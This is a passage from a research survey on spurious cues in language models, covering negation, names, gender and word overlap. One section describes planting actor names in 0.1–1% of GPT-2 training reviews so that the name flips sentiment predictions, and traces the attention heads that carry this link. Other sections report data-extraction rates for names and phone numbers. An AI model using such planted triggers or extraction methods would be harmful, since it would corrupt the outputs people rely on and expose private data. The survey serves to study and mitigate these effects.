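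COPA has another kind of cue, found in its answer alternatives. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 8 to 100 COPA examples, rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences to resemble its pre-training. With up to 32 training examples, RoBERTa did about equally well on questions with and without cues. With 100, it scored 84.6% on questions with cues and 80.0% on those without. This suggests that RoBERTa learns these cues from the COPA data and needs more than a few dozen examples to do so.

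They then looked for cues that link the alternatives to the sentence they explain. They scrambled the words of each alternative and counted an example as having such a cue if most of their RoBERTa models could still solve it. After only eight training examples, accuracy was already 83.0% on examples with a cue, against 55.7% on those without. Eight examples could hardly have taught the model these links, so they more likely came from pre-training. But the way the examples were split also exaggerates the gap, because those that RoBERTa failed with scrambled words were counted as having no cue. Some of the links are also reasonable rather than spurious, such as the one between "hammer" and "toe".

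### Was negation the real problem?

Kavumba and colleagues offer two explanations for BERT's different results on the two tests. One is that ARCT is harder because it requires knowledge of the world and several steps of reasoning, whereas a system can solve much of COPA by association. The older method based on word co-occurrence had already reached 71.4% on COPA.

Their other explanation is that BERT responds too little to negation. Earlier work had found that adding "not" to a sentence often made little difference to BERT's predictions. The claims in a mirrored ARCT pair differ only by a negation. If BERT treats them as nearly the same, it will choose the same warrant for both and score 50%, even if it chose that warrant by following the original argument. COPA's mirrored examples avoid this problem because people wrote new sentences for them.

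This is a serious objection to Niven and Kao's conclusion that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". A score of 50% on the mirrored test shows that BERT did not respond properly to the changed claim, but it does not show why. The objection does not affect the experiment with warrants alone, which involved no negated claims, so the 71% score there still shows that BERT could do well without any argument.

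The two studies also used mirrored examples differently. Niven and Kao trained BERT on ARCT data that still contained the cues and used mirrored arguments only as a test. Kavumba and colleagues used mirrored examples as a remedy, training on balanced data and testing on the original examples. Niven and Kao mention in a footnote that training on mirrored examples raises accuracy above chance. They attribute the improvement to word patterns that link claims with warrants, which their main experiment prevents a model from exploiting. The two tests therefore differ less than the headline scores suggest.

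### Later results on both tests

By 2021, some other models could do well on the mirrored version of ARCT. Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcutted Commonsense*, fine-tuned several models on it. RoBERTa averaged 81.5% over five runs, and T5, a Google model about twice its size, averaged 74.3%. GPT-2 scored only 54.0%. RoBERTa is almost the same size as the large version of BERT, so size does not explain why it did better than BERT. RoBERTa had more pre-training, but it was also fine-tuned on mirrored examples, which BERT lacked in Niven and Kao's main experiment.

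To do this well, RoBERTa must have responded to the negated claims. When Branco and colleagues removed the claim, accuracy was exactly 50%, as it has to be. But removing the reason lowered the best run's accuracy only from 83.1% to 78.5%, which they take as a sign that RoBERTa was using some shortcut. They searched for words that could explain the result and found none strong enough. They also checked whether the test set and the pre-training data shared any text, in case RoBERTa had memorised the answers, and found none.

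A shortcut could combine the claim and the warrant. For example, matching a negated claim with a negated warrant solves both versions of the Google argument, although neither negation predicts the answer by itself. But a careful reader could often answer correctly without the reason too. The fact that other search engines do not redirect to Google is evidence against a harmful monopoly, even if nobody mentions that people can choose. RoBERTa's success without the reason therefore does not prove that it used a spurious cue.

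Larger models do well on the original ARCT without fine-tuning. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) gave several models instructions for the task, either alone or with four solved examples. They scored the models on a scale from 0 to 1 that averages performance over the two possible answers. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) scored 0.865 with instructions alone and 0.908 with the examples, while Qwen3 (32 billion) scored 0.850 and 0.876. People trained for the task had averaged 90.9% accuracy.

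Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the scores to 0.549 for Llama and 0.673 for Qwen. Ajjour and colleagues found that, across the benchmark's reasoning tasks, Llama often failed to follow the required answer format and Qwen often ran out of space before giving an answer, so these low scores are poor evidence of how well the models understand arguments.

A model that has not trained on ARCT's 1,210 examples cannot have learnt from them that "not" marks the correct warrant, and this rule barely helps on the test set anyway. The high scores are therefore unlikely to come from this cue. However, Ajjour and colleagues used the original test set, so their results do not show whether these models would change their answers when the claim is reversed.

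Language models have become better at detecting negation, though not steadily. *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* (2023) tested successive OpenAI models. GPT-2 gave the same answer every time and scored 50%, GPT-3 scored 60.6%, and GPT-4 scored 78.3%, but another model in the comparison scored 43%.

Strong models now score too high on COPA for it to distinguish between them. *CausalEval* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 100% for both GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, and 95.8% for people. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 99.1% for Claude 3 on COPA, but only 86.1% on e-CARE, another test of cause and effect. Neither paper's COPA results separate examples with cues from those without, though a model that scores 100% can have no gap between the two.

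High scores on an old public test may also reflect memorization. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) found near-perfect accuracy on COPA for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, but warns that models may have seen the test examples during training. A model that remembers the answers can score well without using the cues or understanding causes, and balancing the training set would not reveal this.

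## Person names in fake-news detection and other tasks

A person's name is easier to isolate as a cue than "not", because replacing it with another name seldom changes the correct label. The people in the news also change over time, so a link between a name and a label may hold only for the period a dataset covers. Both points matter for fake-news detection, where developers train a model on stories from one period and use it on later stories about other people.

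### Names in four fake-news datasets

In *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021) examined four English datasets. They took 7,861 headlines, dated 2007 to 2015, from MultiFC, a collection from fact-checking organisations. Horne17 has 251 articles about the 2016 US presidential election, Celebrity has 500 articles about celebrities from 2016 and 2017, and Constraint has 10,700 social media posts about COVID-19 from 2020. Each dataset has about as many real items as fake ones.

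To find two-word phrases that go with one label, they used local mutual information (LMI). For a phrase w and a label l:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log[p(l | w) / p(l)]

Here p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are w in a text labelled l, p(l | w) is the share of w's occurrences that are in texts labelled l, and p(l) is the share of all phrase occurrences that are in texts labelled l. The logarithm is positive if w appears with the label more often than an average phrase does. Multiplying by p(w, l) favours common phrases, so in Constraint "has been" has the same LMI for the fake label as "donald trump", although only 52% of its occurrences are in fake posts, compared with 98% for "donald trump". LMI ranks phrases but, unlike Gardner and colleagues' test, does not check whether a skew could be due to chance.

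Names were prominent among the phrases most strongly linked to the fake label in all four datasets, while those linked to the real label were mostly ordinary, such as "more than" and "would be". In Constraint, "bill gates" and "president trump" appeared almost exclusively in fake posts. The skews in MultiFC were weaker and went both ways, with 69% of the occurrences of "barack obama" in fake headlines and 69% of those of "mitt romney" in real ones.

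"Donald trump" also tops the fake list in Horne17, but only 42% of its occurrences there are in fake articles. It ranks so high because the fake articles contain much less text than the real ones. In the same dataset, 94% of the occurrences of "mr. trump" are in real articles. Both phrases refer to the same man, so "mr. trump" probably reflects the house style of certain newspapers.

### How much accuracy the names cost

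Murayama and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 80% of each dataset, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on the test portions of the other three. They repeated this after replacing each person's name with a role from Wikidata, a public database. Both "barack obama" in 2015 and "donald trump" in 2020 became "President of the United States". The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent with the original names, then with roles.

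| Trained on | Tested on MultiFC | Tested on Horne17 | Tested on Celebrity | Tested on Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFC | 68.1 → 67.5 | 70.6 → 74.6 | 66.0 → 59.0 | 53.0 → 68.9 |
| Horne17 | 50.4 → 52.5 | 74.6 → 72.5 | 67.0 → 62.0 | 48.1 → 48.7 |
| Celebrity | 53.3 → 55.5 | 45.1 → 54.9 | 76.0 → 73.0 | 58.3 → 72.4 |
| Constraint | 54.2 → 55.6 | 56.8 → 60.7 | 58.0 → 57.0 | 96.0 → 96.7 |

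A model trained on Constraint had 96.0% accuracy on new posts from the same dataset, while a model trained on MultiFC had only 53.0% on those posts, about the same as always answering "real". Replacing people's names with their roles raised the second model's accuracy to 68.9%. The replacement helped in nine of the twelve cross-dataset tests, and the three exceptions were all on Celebrity.

Many of these differences could be due to chance because the test sets are small. Horne17's has about 51 articles, so each article accounts for about two percentage points, and the apparent gain from 45.1% to 54.9% comes from five articles. Celebrity's has 100 articles, which gives a standard error of 4 to 5 points. Constraint's test set has more than 2,000 posts, so chance cannot explain its 16-point gain.

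It is less clear that this gain came from correcting false associations with particular people. Deleting every name of a person, place or organisation raised accuracy on the same test to 66.4%, and replacing each with a generic tag such as "person" or "location" raised it to 68.0%. The roles therefore added little. They may even have preserved a spurious correlation, since Obama's name appeared mostly in fake headlines in MultiFC and Trump's mostly in fake posts in Constraint, so the tag for a president would be associated with the "fake" label in both datasets.

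How names were hidden also affected accuracy more than one would expect if names were the main problem. For BERT trained on Celebrity and tested on Constraint, deleting names raised accuracy from 58.3% to 76.3%, but replacing them with generic tags lowered it slightly, to 56.8%.

Besides names, the datasets differ in topic, source and kind of text. Many of Constraint's real posts seem to be official updates, with phrases such as "states reported" and "managed isolation" that almost never occur in its fake posts. When Murayama and colleagues deleted all named entities from Constraint, BERT still scored 95.9% within the dataset, so it did not need names to do well. Learning to recognise official updates would not help a model classify political headlines.

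A fairer test keeps the source fixed and changes only the period. Of the four datasets, only MultiFC has enough dates for this. After training on headlines from 2012 to 2015, BERT correctly classified 63.9% of those from 2016 to 2018. Replacing names with roles raised this to 66.4%, and deleting names raised it to 65.9%, but replacing them with generic tags did not help. The gain from roles is statistically significant, but it is a sixth of the gain between MultiFC and Constraint.

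In *Generalizing to the Future*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. Between 2010 and 2017, 29 posts mentioned Donald Trump, and 3% of them were fake. In 2018, 144 posts mentioned him, and 67% were fake. None of the eight earlier posts about the footballer Lionel Messi were fake, but 89% of the 95 from 2018 were. A quarter of the training posts were fake, so eight posts picked at random would all be real about one time in ten. The early Messi posts may therefore be an example of the chance skew that affects rare names.

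Zhu and colleagues trained two models together, one on only the names of people, places and companies in a post and the other on the whole text. During training, they predicted with a weighted sum of the two models' scores, so that the first model could capture whatever the names alone predicted. They then discarded the first model and used only the second. For BERT, this raised macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to real and fake posts, from 0.760 to 0.771 on posts from 2018. Their method also randomly deleted or masked words during training, which may explain part of this small gain.

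They warn that detectors may amplify the skew in the data, but neither they nor Murayama and colleagues measure amplification in rates. Their results are evidence only that relying on names somewhat reduces accuracy on later news.

### Politicians who appear once

A name's familiarity can also affect a model's predictions, whatever label the name has. In *Masking Actor Information Leads to Fairer Political Claims Detection*, Dayanik and Padó (2020) fine-tuned a German BERT model to find political claims, which are statements that call for or reject a specific future action. They used 959 newspaper articles from the German immigration debate of 2015. They measured recall, the share of actual claims that the model found, on 879 claims that name the person or group making them.

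Recall was 74.5% for claimants who occur once in the data, 77.0% for those who occur two or three times, and 78.0% for those who occur more often. Dayanik and Padó conclude that a previously seen name had become a strong sign of a claim. They consider this unfair because the model misses a larger share of the claims made by people who already get little coverage.

The 3.5-point difference is weak evidence by itself for what they call a strong bias, because the lowest group has only 122 claims and its recall has a standard error of about 4 points. Their remedy, replacing all personal names and pronouns with a placeholder, provides better evidence. It raised recall in the lowest group to 81.4% and lowered it slightly in the highest, to 77.2%. Overall performance stayed about the same, though it should have dropped if names had been useful evidence about a claim.

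The gap was wider on articles about the German debate on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. There the model found 44.9% of the claims by people who had appeared once in the training data and 52.5% of those by people who had appeared more than three times. Masking only the names raised these figures to 48.5% and 54.3%, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. People who appear often in the news may also word their claims more conventionally, and masking cannot remove that difference.

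### Planting a link between a name and a label

In natural data, a name comes with a topic, a period and a style. Researchers can separate the name from these by planting it themselves. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on short extracts from 24,862 film reviews. In about 72 of them (0.3%), they replaced an actor's name with one of two chosen names, using one only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. They matched each replacement to the original actor's gender because a first name can itself signal gender.

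They then tested each new review three times, changing only the name. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Review | Original name | Name linked to positive | Name linked to negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1 | 96.8 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 69.9 | 33.4 | 87.4 |

Inserting a name associated with the opposite label lowered accuracy by 30 points on positive reviews and 36 points on negative ones. When 1% of the training reviews contained planted names, the model misclassified every review with a name associated with the wrong label. Planting names in just 0.1% of the training reviews, about 25, still had a clear effect. At that frequency, accuracy fell by 4 points even when only 80% of the reviews containing the planted name had the associated label, so a few counterexamples did not stop the model from relying on the name.

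This experiment isolates the effect of a name much better than comparisons between news datasets, because the review stays the same. It does not show that natural names have effects this large. If a natural name occurred 25 times under one label, the cause would almost certainly be skewed data collection rather than chance. The reviews were only two sentences long, which left the model little other evidence.

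### Surnames and facts about invented people

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* applies the same idea to questions about facts. Its data describe 20,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. Each surname has an assigned value for an attribute. With probability ρ, a person gets the value assigned to their surname, and otherwise gets one at random from all K possible values. The share of people with a given surname who have its assigned value is therefore

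ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

With 100 possible cities, guessing a person's birth city from their surname is right 1% of the time at ρ = 0 and about 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9, the strongest correlation in the study. The surname is useful for guessing where a stranger was born, but it isn't enough to establish where a particular person was born.

The researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 on 50 differently worded descriptions of each of 10,000 people. They then fine-tuned the models on 30 question-answer pairs about each of 5,000 of these people, mixed with questions about people absent from the earlier training, for which the answer was "I don't know". They tested the models on the other 5,000 known people and on 5,000 unknown people whose names had the same distribution.

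As ρ rose, the models correctly answered fewer questions about known people and refused fewer questions about unknown ones. Models with 1 billion parameters did no better in this respect than those with 100 million. Nearly all the lost accuracy on known people came from the models saying "I don't know", and wrong answers about them were rare.

One possible explanation is that a model learns full names less well when the surname nearly determines the answer. The model then has more difficulty distinguishing known from unknown people who share a surname, and so identifying which questions to refuse.

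The correlation in this experiment came from the pre-training data, not from fine-tuning. A variant put a cue only in the fine-tuning data, linking one way of phrasing a question to one attribute, a person's profession. Accuracy on known people and refusals for unknown ones again fell as the link grew stronger. The researchers also trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, further on the invented people. In this model, as in those trained from scratch, methods that try to detect false answers from a model's confidence or internal activity were less effective at high ρ.

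### How a model stores the link

A language model represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and words it treats alike have similar vectors. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) used this to study how fine-tuning affects a cue in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*. They gave RoBERTa one word at a time, used the average output of its last layer as the word's vector, and found the words in its vocabulary with the most similar vectors.

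One experiment used a dataset of online comments filtered so that every comment containing "people" was toxic. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "people" included "women", "person" and "citizens". Afterwards they were mostly swear words and insults, such as "idiots" and "coward". In product reviews filtered in the same way, "movie" moved next to "disappointing" and "flawed", and "book" next to "perfect" and "remarkable".

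The same happened to names in unfiltered data. In a standard set of film reviews, 92% of the examples with "spielberg" were positive, and the word's neighbours changed from similar-looking names, such as "spiegel" and "goldberg", to words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable". In the comments, 94% of the examples with "Canada" were toxic, and its neighbours changed from other countries to insults.

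To measure the change, Chew and colleagues took a word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning and compared the probabilities that a separate model, trained on unfiltered reviews, gave them. The average probability changed by 67 percentage points for "movie" and by only 0.03 for "film", a near-synonym with no planted link. Fine-tuning had therefore attached the label to a particular word rather than to the general idea of a film.

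They describe this as the word losing its meaning. That may be too strong, because the last layer feeds directly into the classifier, so words that predict the same label should lie close together there. The new neighbours show that "people" and "idiots" have become similar for this task, but earlier layers may still distinguish them.

Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the model's parameters made the model rely less on the cue. On unfiltered product reviews containing "book" or "movie", ordinary fine-tuning on the filtered data gave 53.3% accuracy, little better than guessing. A penalty for moving parameters away from their pre-trained values raised this to 91.3%, close to the 95.6% of a model trained on unfiltered data. Freezing RoBERTa and training only a classifier on its output gave 77.3%, 12 points below the frozen model's accuracy on reviews with the planted link. As with COPA,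 a classifier can learn a cue from unchanged vectors. Fine-tuning therefore stores much of the link, but not all of it, by changing the pre-trained model.

Eshuijs and colleagues traced how GPT-2 connects a name to a label. They ran the model on a review with a planted name, but replaced one component's output with the output it had produced for the same review with a neutral name. If the prediction changed, that component helped connect the name to the label.

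The name influenced the prediction in two main stages. Early in the network, layers that process each word separately (mainly the first one) added information to the model's representation of the name. Near the end, a few attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, focused on the name and pushed the prediction towards the label associated with it. One head in the last layers accounted for most of this push.

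Copying only this route's activity from a review with the "negative" name to the same review with a neutral name reproduced over half of the name's effect on positive reviews and about two thirds on negative ones. When Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the heads, the average loss of accuracy from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than a point. The model therefore used largely separate parts to process the planted name and the rest of the review. They caution that other cues may work differently, and that later heads can compensate for those switched off.

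### Relying on a name without being able to reproduce it

A model can use a link between a name and a label only when the name is in its input. Extracting a name requires the model to produce the name when given other text, so a failed attempt is not evidence that a classifier ignores names.

In *Memorization of Named Entities in Fine-tuned BERT Models*, Diera, Lell and colleagues (2022) tried to extract names of people, organisations and places, as well as amounts, from fine-tuned BERT models. They fine-tuned BERT either to sort 6,000 emails from the energy company Enron into seven folders or to sort about 344,000 blog posts by topic. They then replaced the trained classifier with BERT's original word-prediction component, generated 20,000 texts from each model and searched them for names and amounts that appeared in the fine-tuning data.

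No model produced as many as 10% of them, and BERT without fine-tuning produced about as many as the fine-tuned models. Of the people's names in the emails that were absent from BERT's pre-training data, the fully fine-tuned model produced 2.3%, compared with 4.1% before fine-tuning. For the blogs, the figures were 4.1% and 3.4%. Diera and colleagues suspect that most of the hits were simple names that BERT can put together by chance from common pieces of words.

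BERT is poorly suited to this test because it is trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides, whereas here it had to generate text from left to right. The word-prediction component had also not been trained with the altered model. The low rates show that the names were hard to elicit in this way, but they do not establish how much BERT had stored.

Text-generating models can reproduce some names from their fine-tuning data, but not reliably. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several such models on German hospital records to write follow-up plans. Patients' and doctors' names appeared in the records but never in the plans. The researchers gave each model the 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) before a name in the records and checked whether it supplied the right name.

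The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 did so only once before fine-tuning and once after. When the models also received the first letter, fine-tuning raised this model's correct completions from 25 to 91 but lowered those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 83 to 48. The smaller model's 91 correct completions covered only 15 different names. How often a name occurred in the training data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the smaller model produced it.

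Other details are much easier to extract. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that, given the preceding text, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters reproduced 33.5% of the phone numbers that had occurred once in its fine-tuning data. Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters reproduced 44.8% of such numbers and over 94% of those that had occurred five times. The names in the hospital records may have been harder to extract because training on the follow-up plans gave the models no direct practice in writing those names.

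## Gender and occupation in short biographies

The effect of gender is harder to trace than that of a planted name, which can affect a model only through the data that contain it. Most nurses are women both in a large set of biographies and in the web text used to pre-train language models. A fine-tuned model that links women with nursing could have learnt this from either source, and the right remedy depends on which it was.

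### A gap that follows the existing imbalance

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Each occupation label comes from the biography's opening sentence, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and a classifier has to predict it from the rest of the text. They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, which limited the dataset to two genders.

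The researchers trained three classifiers: one that used only the presence of each word, one that averaged the words' vectors, and a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order. None was a pre-trained language model, although the last two used word vectors learnt from web text.

For each occupation, they measured the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people in the occupation whom the classifier recognises, separately for women and men. The gap is the difference:

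gap(surgeon) = TPR(women surgeons) − TPR(men surgeons)

The gap rose with the share of women in an occupation, and the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three classifiers. The classifiers tended to miss women in mostly male occupations and men in mostly female ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that such a gap makes the existing imbalance worse. If women are a share π of the people in an occupation, their share of those the classifier recognises is

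π × TPR(women) / [π × TPR(women) + (1 − π) × TPR(men)]

If the two rates are equal, this is simply π. If the rate for women is lower, it is less than π.

Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The word-based classifier recognised 54.5% of these women and 71% of the men as surgeons. A recruiter who relied on it to search a group of 1,000 surgeons with the same share of women would find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men, so women would be only 11.6% of the surgeons found.

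This is close to amplification in rates but not identical, because the calculation leaves out people whom the classifier wrongly calls surgeons.

The imbalance can grow over repeated rounds. If the surgeons the classifier identified in one round became the pool for the next, and the two rates stayed the same, women would make up about 9% of the pool after the second round. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds, with the gap between the rates widening as the share of women fell, and the imbalance kept growing. The simulation assumes that the classifier alone decides who stays in the pool, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not forecast hiring.

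A similar loop can occur when a model is trained on its own output. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 of these biographies. Then, in each of five rounds, they had the model complete the openings of real biographies and trained it on the results. Their gap score, based on the squared gap for each occupation, was 10.3 for the original model, 13.2 after training on the human biographies and 19.4 after the fifth round.

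The score did not keep growing when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. It peaked at 18.8 in the second round and was back to 13.5 by the fifth. But the model's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 72% by then, so this was hardly an improvement.

### What removing names and pronouns changed

De-Arteaga and colleagues also trained the classifiers on biographies without first names, gendered pronouns or titles such as "Mrs". Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps shrank, but some were still large. The correlation between the gap and the share of women fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74, so the classifiers would still compound the imbalance.

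The stripped biographies still revealed gender. On a set with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, where guessing would be 50% accurate, the word-based classifier predicted gender with 65.5% accuracy and the recurrent network with 68.2%. "Women", "husband" and "mother" were among the most useful words. The recurrent network's attention to "women" in predicting occupations increased when the pronouns were removed. Many other words are weakly correlated with gender, and deleting them all would leave little text to classify.

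De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured the direct effect of pronouns by removing first names from the test biographies, swapping the pronouns and rerunning the classifiers trained on the full text. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the classifier. The word-based classifier had mislabelled some female surgeons as physicians or professors, but labelled them correctly when their biographies said "he".

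Those changes are clear errors, because a pronoun doesn't describe a person's work. The gaps that remain without pronouns are harder to judge. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that men and women may specialise in different parts of an occupation, and a specialism is legitimate evidence of someone's occupation.

### Changing the pre-trained model or the data

Pre-training can produce this bias without any fine-tuning. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) prompted a language model to predict occupations from the same biographies. The model was right more often when the first name suggested the gender stereotypically associated with the occupation. In the experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, most of the gap also existed before the model had trained on any biographies.

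A fine-tuned model's bias does not necessarily come from pre-training. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* by fine-tuning RoBERTa on the biographies with the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, they measured how strongly RoBERTa associated "she" and "he" with each occupation in sentences such as "she is a nurse". Afterwards, they compared its true positive rates for biographies that had originally used "she" with those for biographies that had used "he".

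The researchers altered the pre-trained model in several ways. They replaced its weights with random ones, which amounts to no pre-training, or added random noise to its word vectors. They also used a debiasing method that removes, at various strengths, the part of each word vector most associated with gender.

Altering the pre-trained model, or skipping pre-training, had little effect on the bias after fine-tuning. Across the 28 occupations, the gender gaps in the model without pre-training had a correlation of 0.93 with those in the ordinary model. The correlation was 0.96 with the strongest debiasing and 0.67 or 0.90 with noise, depending on the type of noise. At every strength of debiasing, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

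The run without pre-training shows that the fine-tuning data alone can produce nearly the whole pattern. Pre-training raised accuracy from 80.4% to 86.3% but left the gaps much the same, so there is no sign here that the pre-trained model relies more on gender.

Steed and colleagues then used regression to compare two predictors of the final bias: RoBERTa's pronoun associations before fine-tuning and the share of women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data. For the unaltered model, the associations alone explained about 3% of the variation in bias, and adding the share of women raised this to 50%. Across all versions of the model, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of women went with a 6.5% increase in women's true positive rate relative to men's.

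The regression is weaker evidence than the experiment. Occupations with few women in the biographies probably also have few in the pre-training text, so the estimated effect of the share of women may include some of the effect of associations RoBERTa learnt in pre-training. The template sentences also measure these associations imprecisely, so the regression understates their importance.

Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, but the gender gaps barely changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the originals). The share of women therefore probably did not cause the bias. They suggest that equal numbers do not change the contexts in which words appear. For example, if women surgeons tend to write biographies that look more like those of physicians, a classifier could still misclassify them more often than men.

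A second task suggests another reason. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages and measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments containing terms for groups, such as "gay" or "Jewish". They also trained versions without pre-training, without any mentions of the groups in the fine-tuning data, or without both. The table shows how closely each version's pattern of bias matched the ordinary model's, as a correlation across 50 terms.

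| Model | Mentions kept | Mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1 (the ordinary model) | 0.93 |
| Not pre-trained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern largely persisted when either source was removed, but not when both were. The 0.09 is unsurprising, since a model that has never seen the word "gay" can't have learnt anything about it. The 0.93 is more informative because RoBERTa never saw the terms in fine-tuning, so it must have treated them as toxic because of what it learnt about them in pre-training. When both sources contain the same link, removing it from one may have little effect.

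These correlations compare only the pattern of bias, so they would be just as high if every gap had halved. In the toxicity task, the median bias fell modestly without pre-training, but the largest biases did not.

### Overriding inherited bias in image models

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, had more success with changes to the fine-tuning data. Using photographs of celebrities, they first checked whether bias carries over from pre-training. They pre-trained one model to tell men from women and others to recognise something else, such as hats. They then fine-tuned each on the same 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 attributes.

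The fine-tuning data were identical, so any difference in bias had to come from pre-training. The model pre-trained on gender was more biased than every other model on four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). Models were more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and when it was harder to see than gender.

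With more fine-tuning data, the choice of pre-trained model stopped mattering, at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags.

Wang and Russakovsky then changed the fine-tuning data while keeping the number of examples at 1,024. In one experiment, women were 20% of the people with eye bags in both the training and test images. A widely used pre-trained model, fine-tuned on these data, wrongly reported eye bags 46 percentage points more often for men than for women. Raising that share to 30% in the training images cut the difference to 27 points with no loss of performance. At 40%, the difference was 5 points, with a small loss of performance.

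Giving more weight to existing images of women, instead of collecting new ones, also helped, but less. At 30%, the difference was 34 points. With only 128 training images, the data needed larger changes.

This second experiment shows that a developer can offset much of the bias without knowing its source. It does not show how much of the bias came from pre-training, because a model also learns the link from a training set in which 80% of the people with eye bags are men. Wang and Russakovsky used a single type of image model and retrained all its layers. They note that earlier work in which inherited bias persisted had frozen some layers.

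Their results also help explain those of Steed and colleagues, who fine-tuned RoBERTa on more than 300,000 biographies. If text behaves even somewhat like images, fine-tuning on that much data would leave little of the bias inherited from pretraining. Even the rarest occupation, rapper, has 1,406 biographies, so chance has little effect on its balance of men and women. The biographies are therefore better evidence about the source of a bias than about the effect of small samples.

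### When cleaning the data is not enough

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) found in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* that cleaning a fine-tuning set does not reliably reduce the bias already in a model. Their text had about two and a half times as many male words as female ones. They deleted sentences with strong stereotypes and created about 80,000 new versions of sentences by replacing male words with female ones, which made the counts much more even. They then used LoRA to fine-tune three language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on this text.

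Many earlier studies compared a model fine-tuned on cleaned data with only the original pre-trained model. Görge and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned on the uncleaned text, and it often did as well as the one trained on cleaned text. On one test of bias, where a score of 0 is ideal, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored −4.75 before fine-tuning, −1.16 after training on uncleaned text and −1.55 after training on cleaned text. The improvement came from fine-tuning itself, but without the extra comparison, researchers would have credited the cleaning.

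The cleaning did change the results of a simpler test, in which the models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a". For stereotypically male occupations, female words made up 20% of the gendered words in Llama 3.1's completions after training on uncleaned text, and 47% after training on cleaned text. For stereotypically female occupations, the share rose from 60% to 74%. The gap between the two shrank from 40 points to 27, but the main change was a shift towards female words in both. Görge and colleagues attribute this shift to creating new sentences in only one direction.

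Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in OLMo 3, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They asked each version of the 7-billion-parameter model to write about workers whose gender the prompt did not state. The odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times as high after the first stage of fine-tuning as before it, and 3.1 times as high after the last. The model was still least likely to portray carpenters and mechanics as women.

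The data for the first stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations studied referred to men. Simple counts in the fine-tuning data predicted RoBERTa's bias well, but they would not have predicted this shift.

Görge and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning set of 18.7 million tokens may have been too small to override what the models had learnt in pre-training, but they did not vary its size to check. Size alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with RoBERTa, because the biographies total only about 30 million tokens. The training also differed. RoBERTa had to learn a new task from labelled examples, so the labels could largely determine how it used gender. The Llama models continued to predict ordinary text, which they could already do, and LoRA left their original weights in place.

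## Word overlap as a shortcut, with and without counterexamples

A cue can also be a relation between two texts, such as how many words they share. Researchers find this kind of cue useful because they can easily count the counterexamples in the training data, remove them and retrain the model. A small dataset may contain almost no counterexamples to begin with.

### The overlap rule and the HANS test

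MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label is usually entailment. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor".

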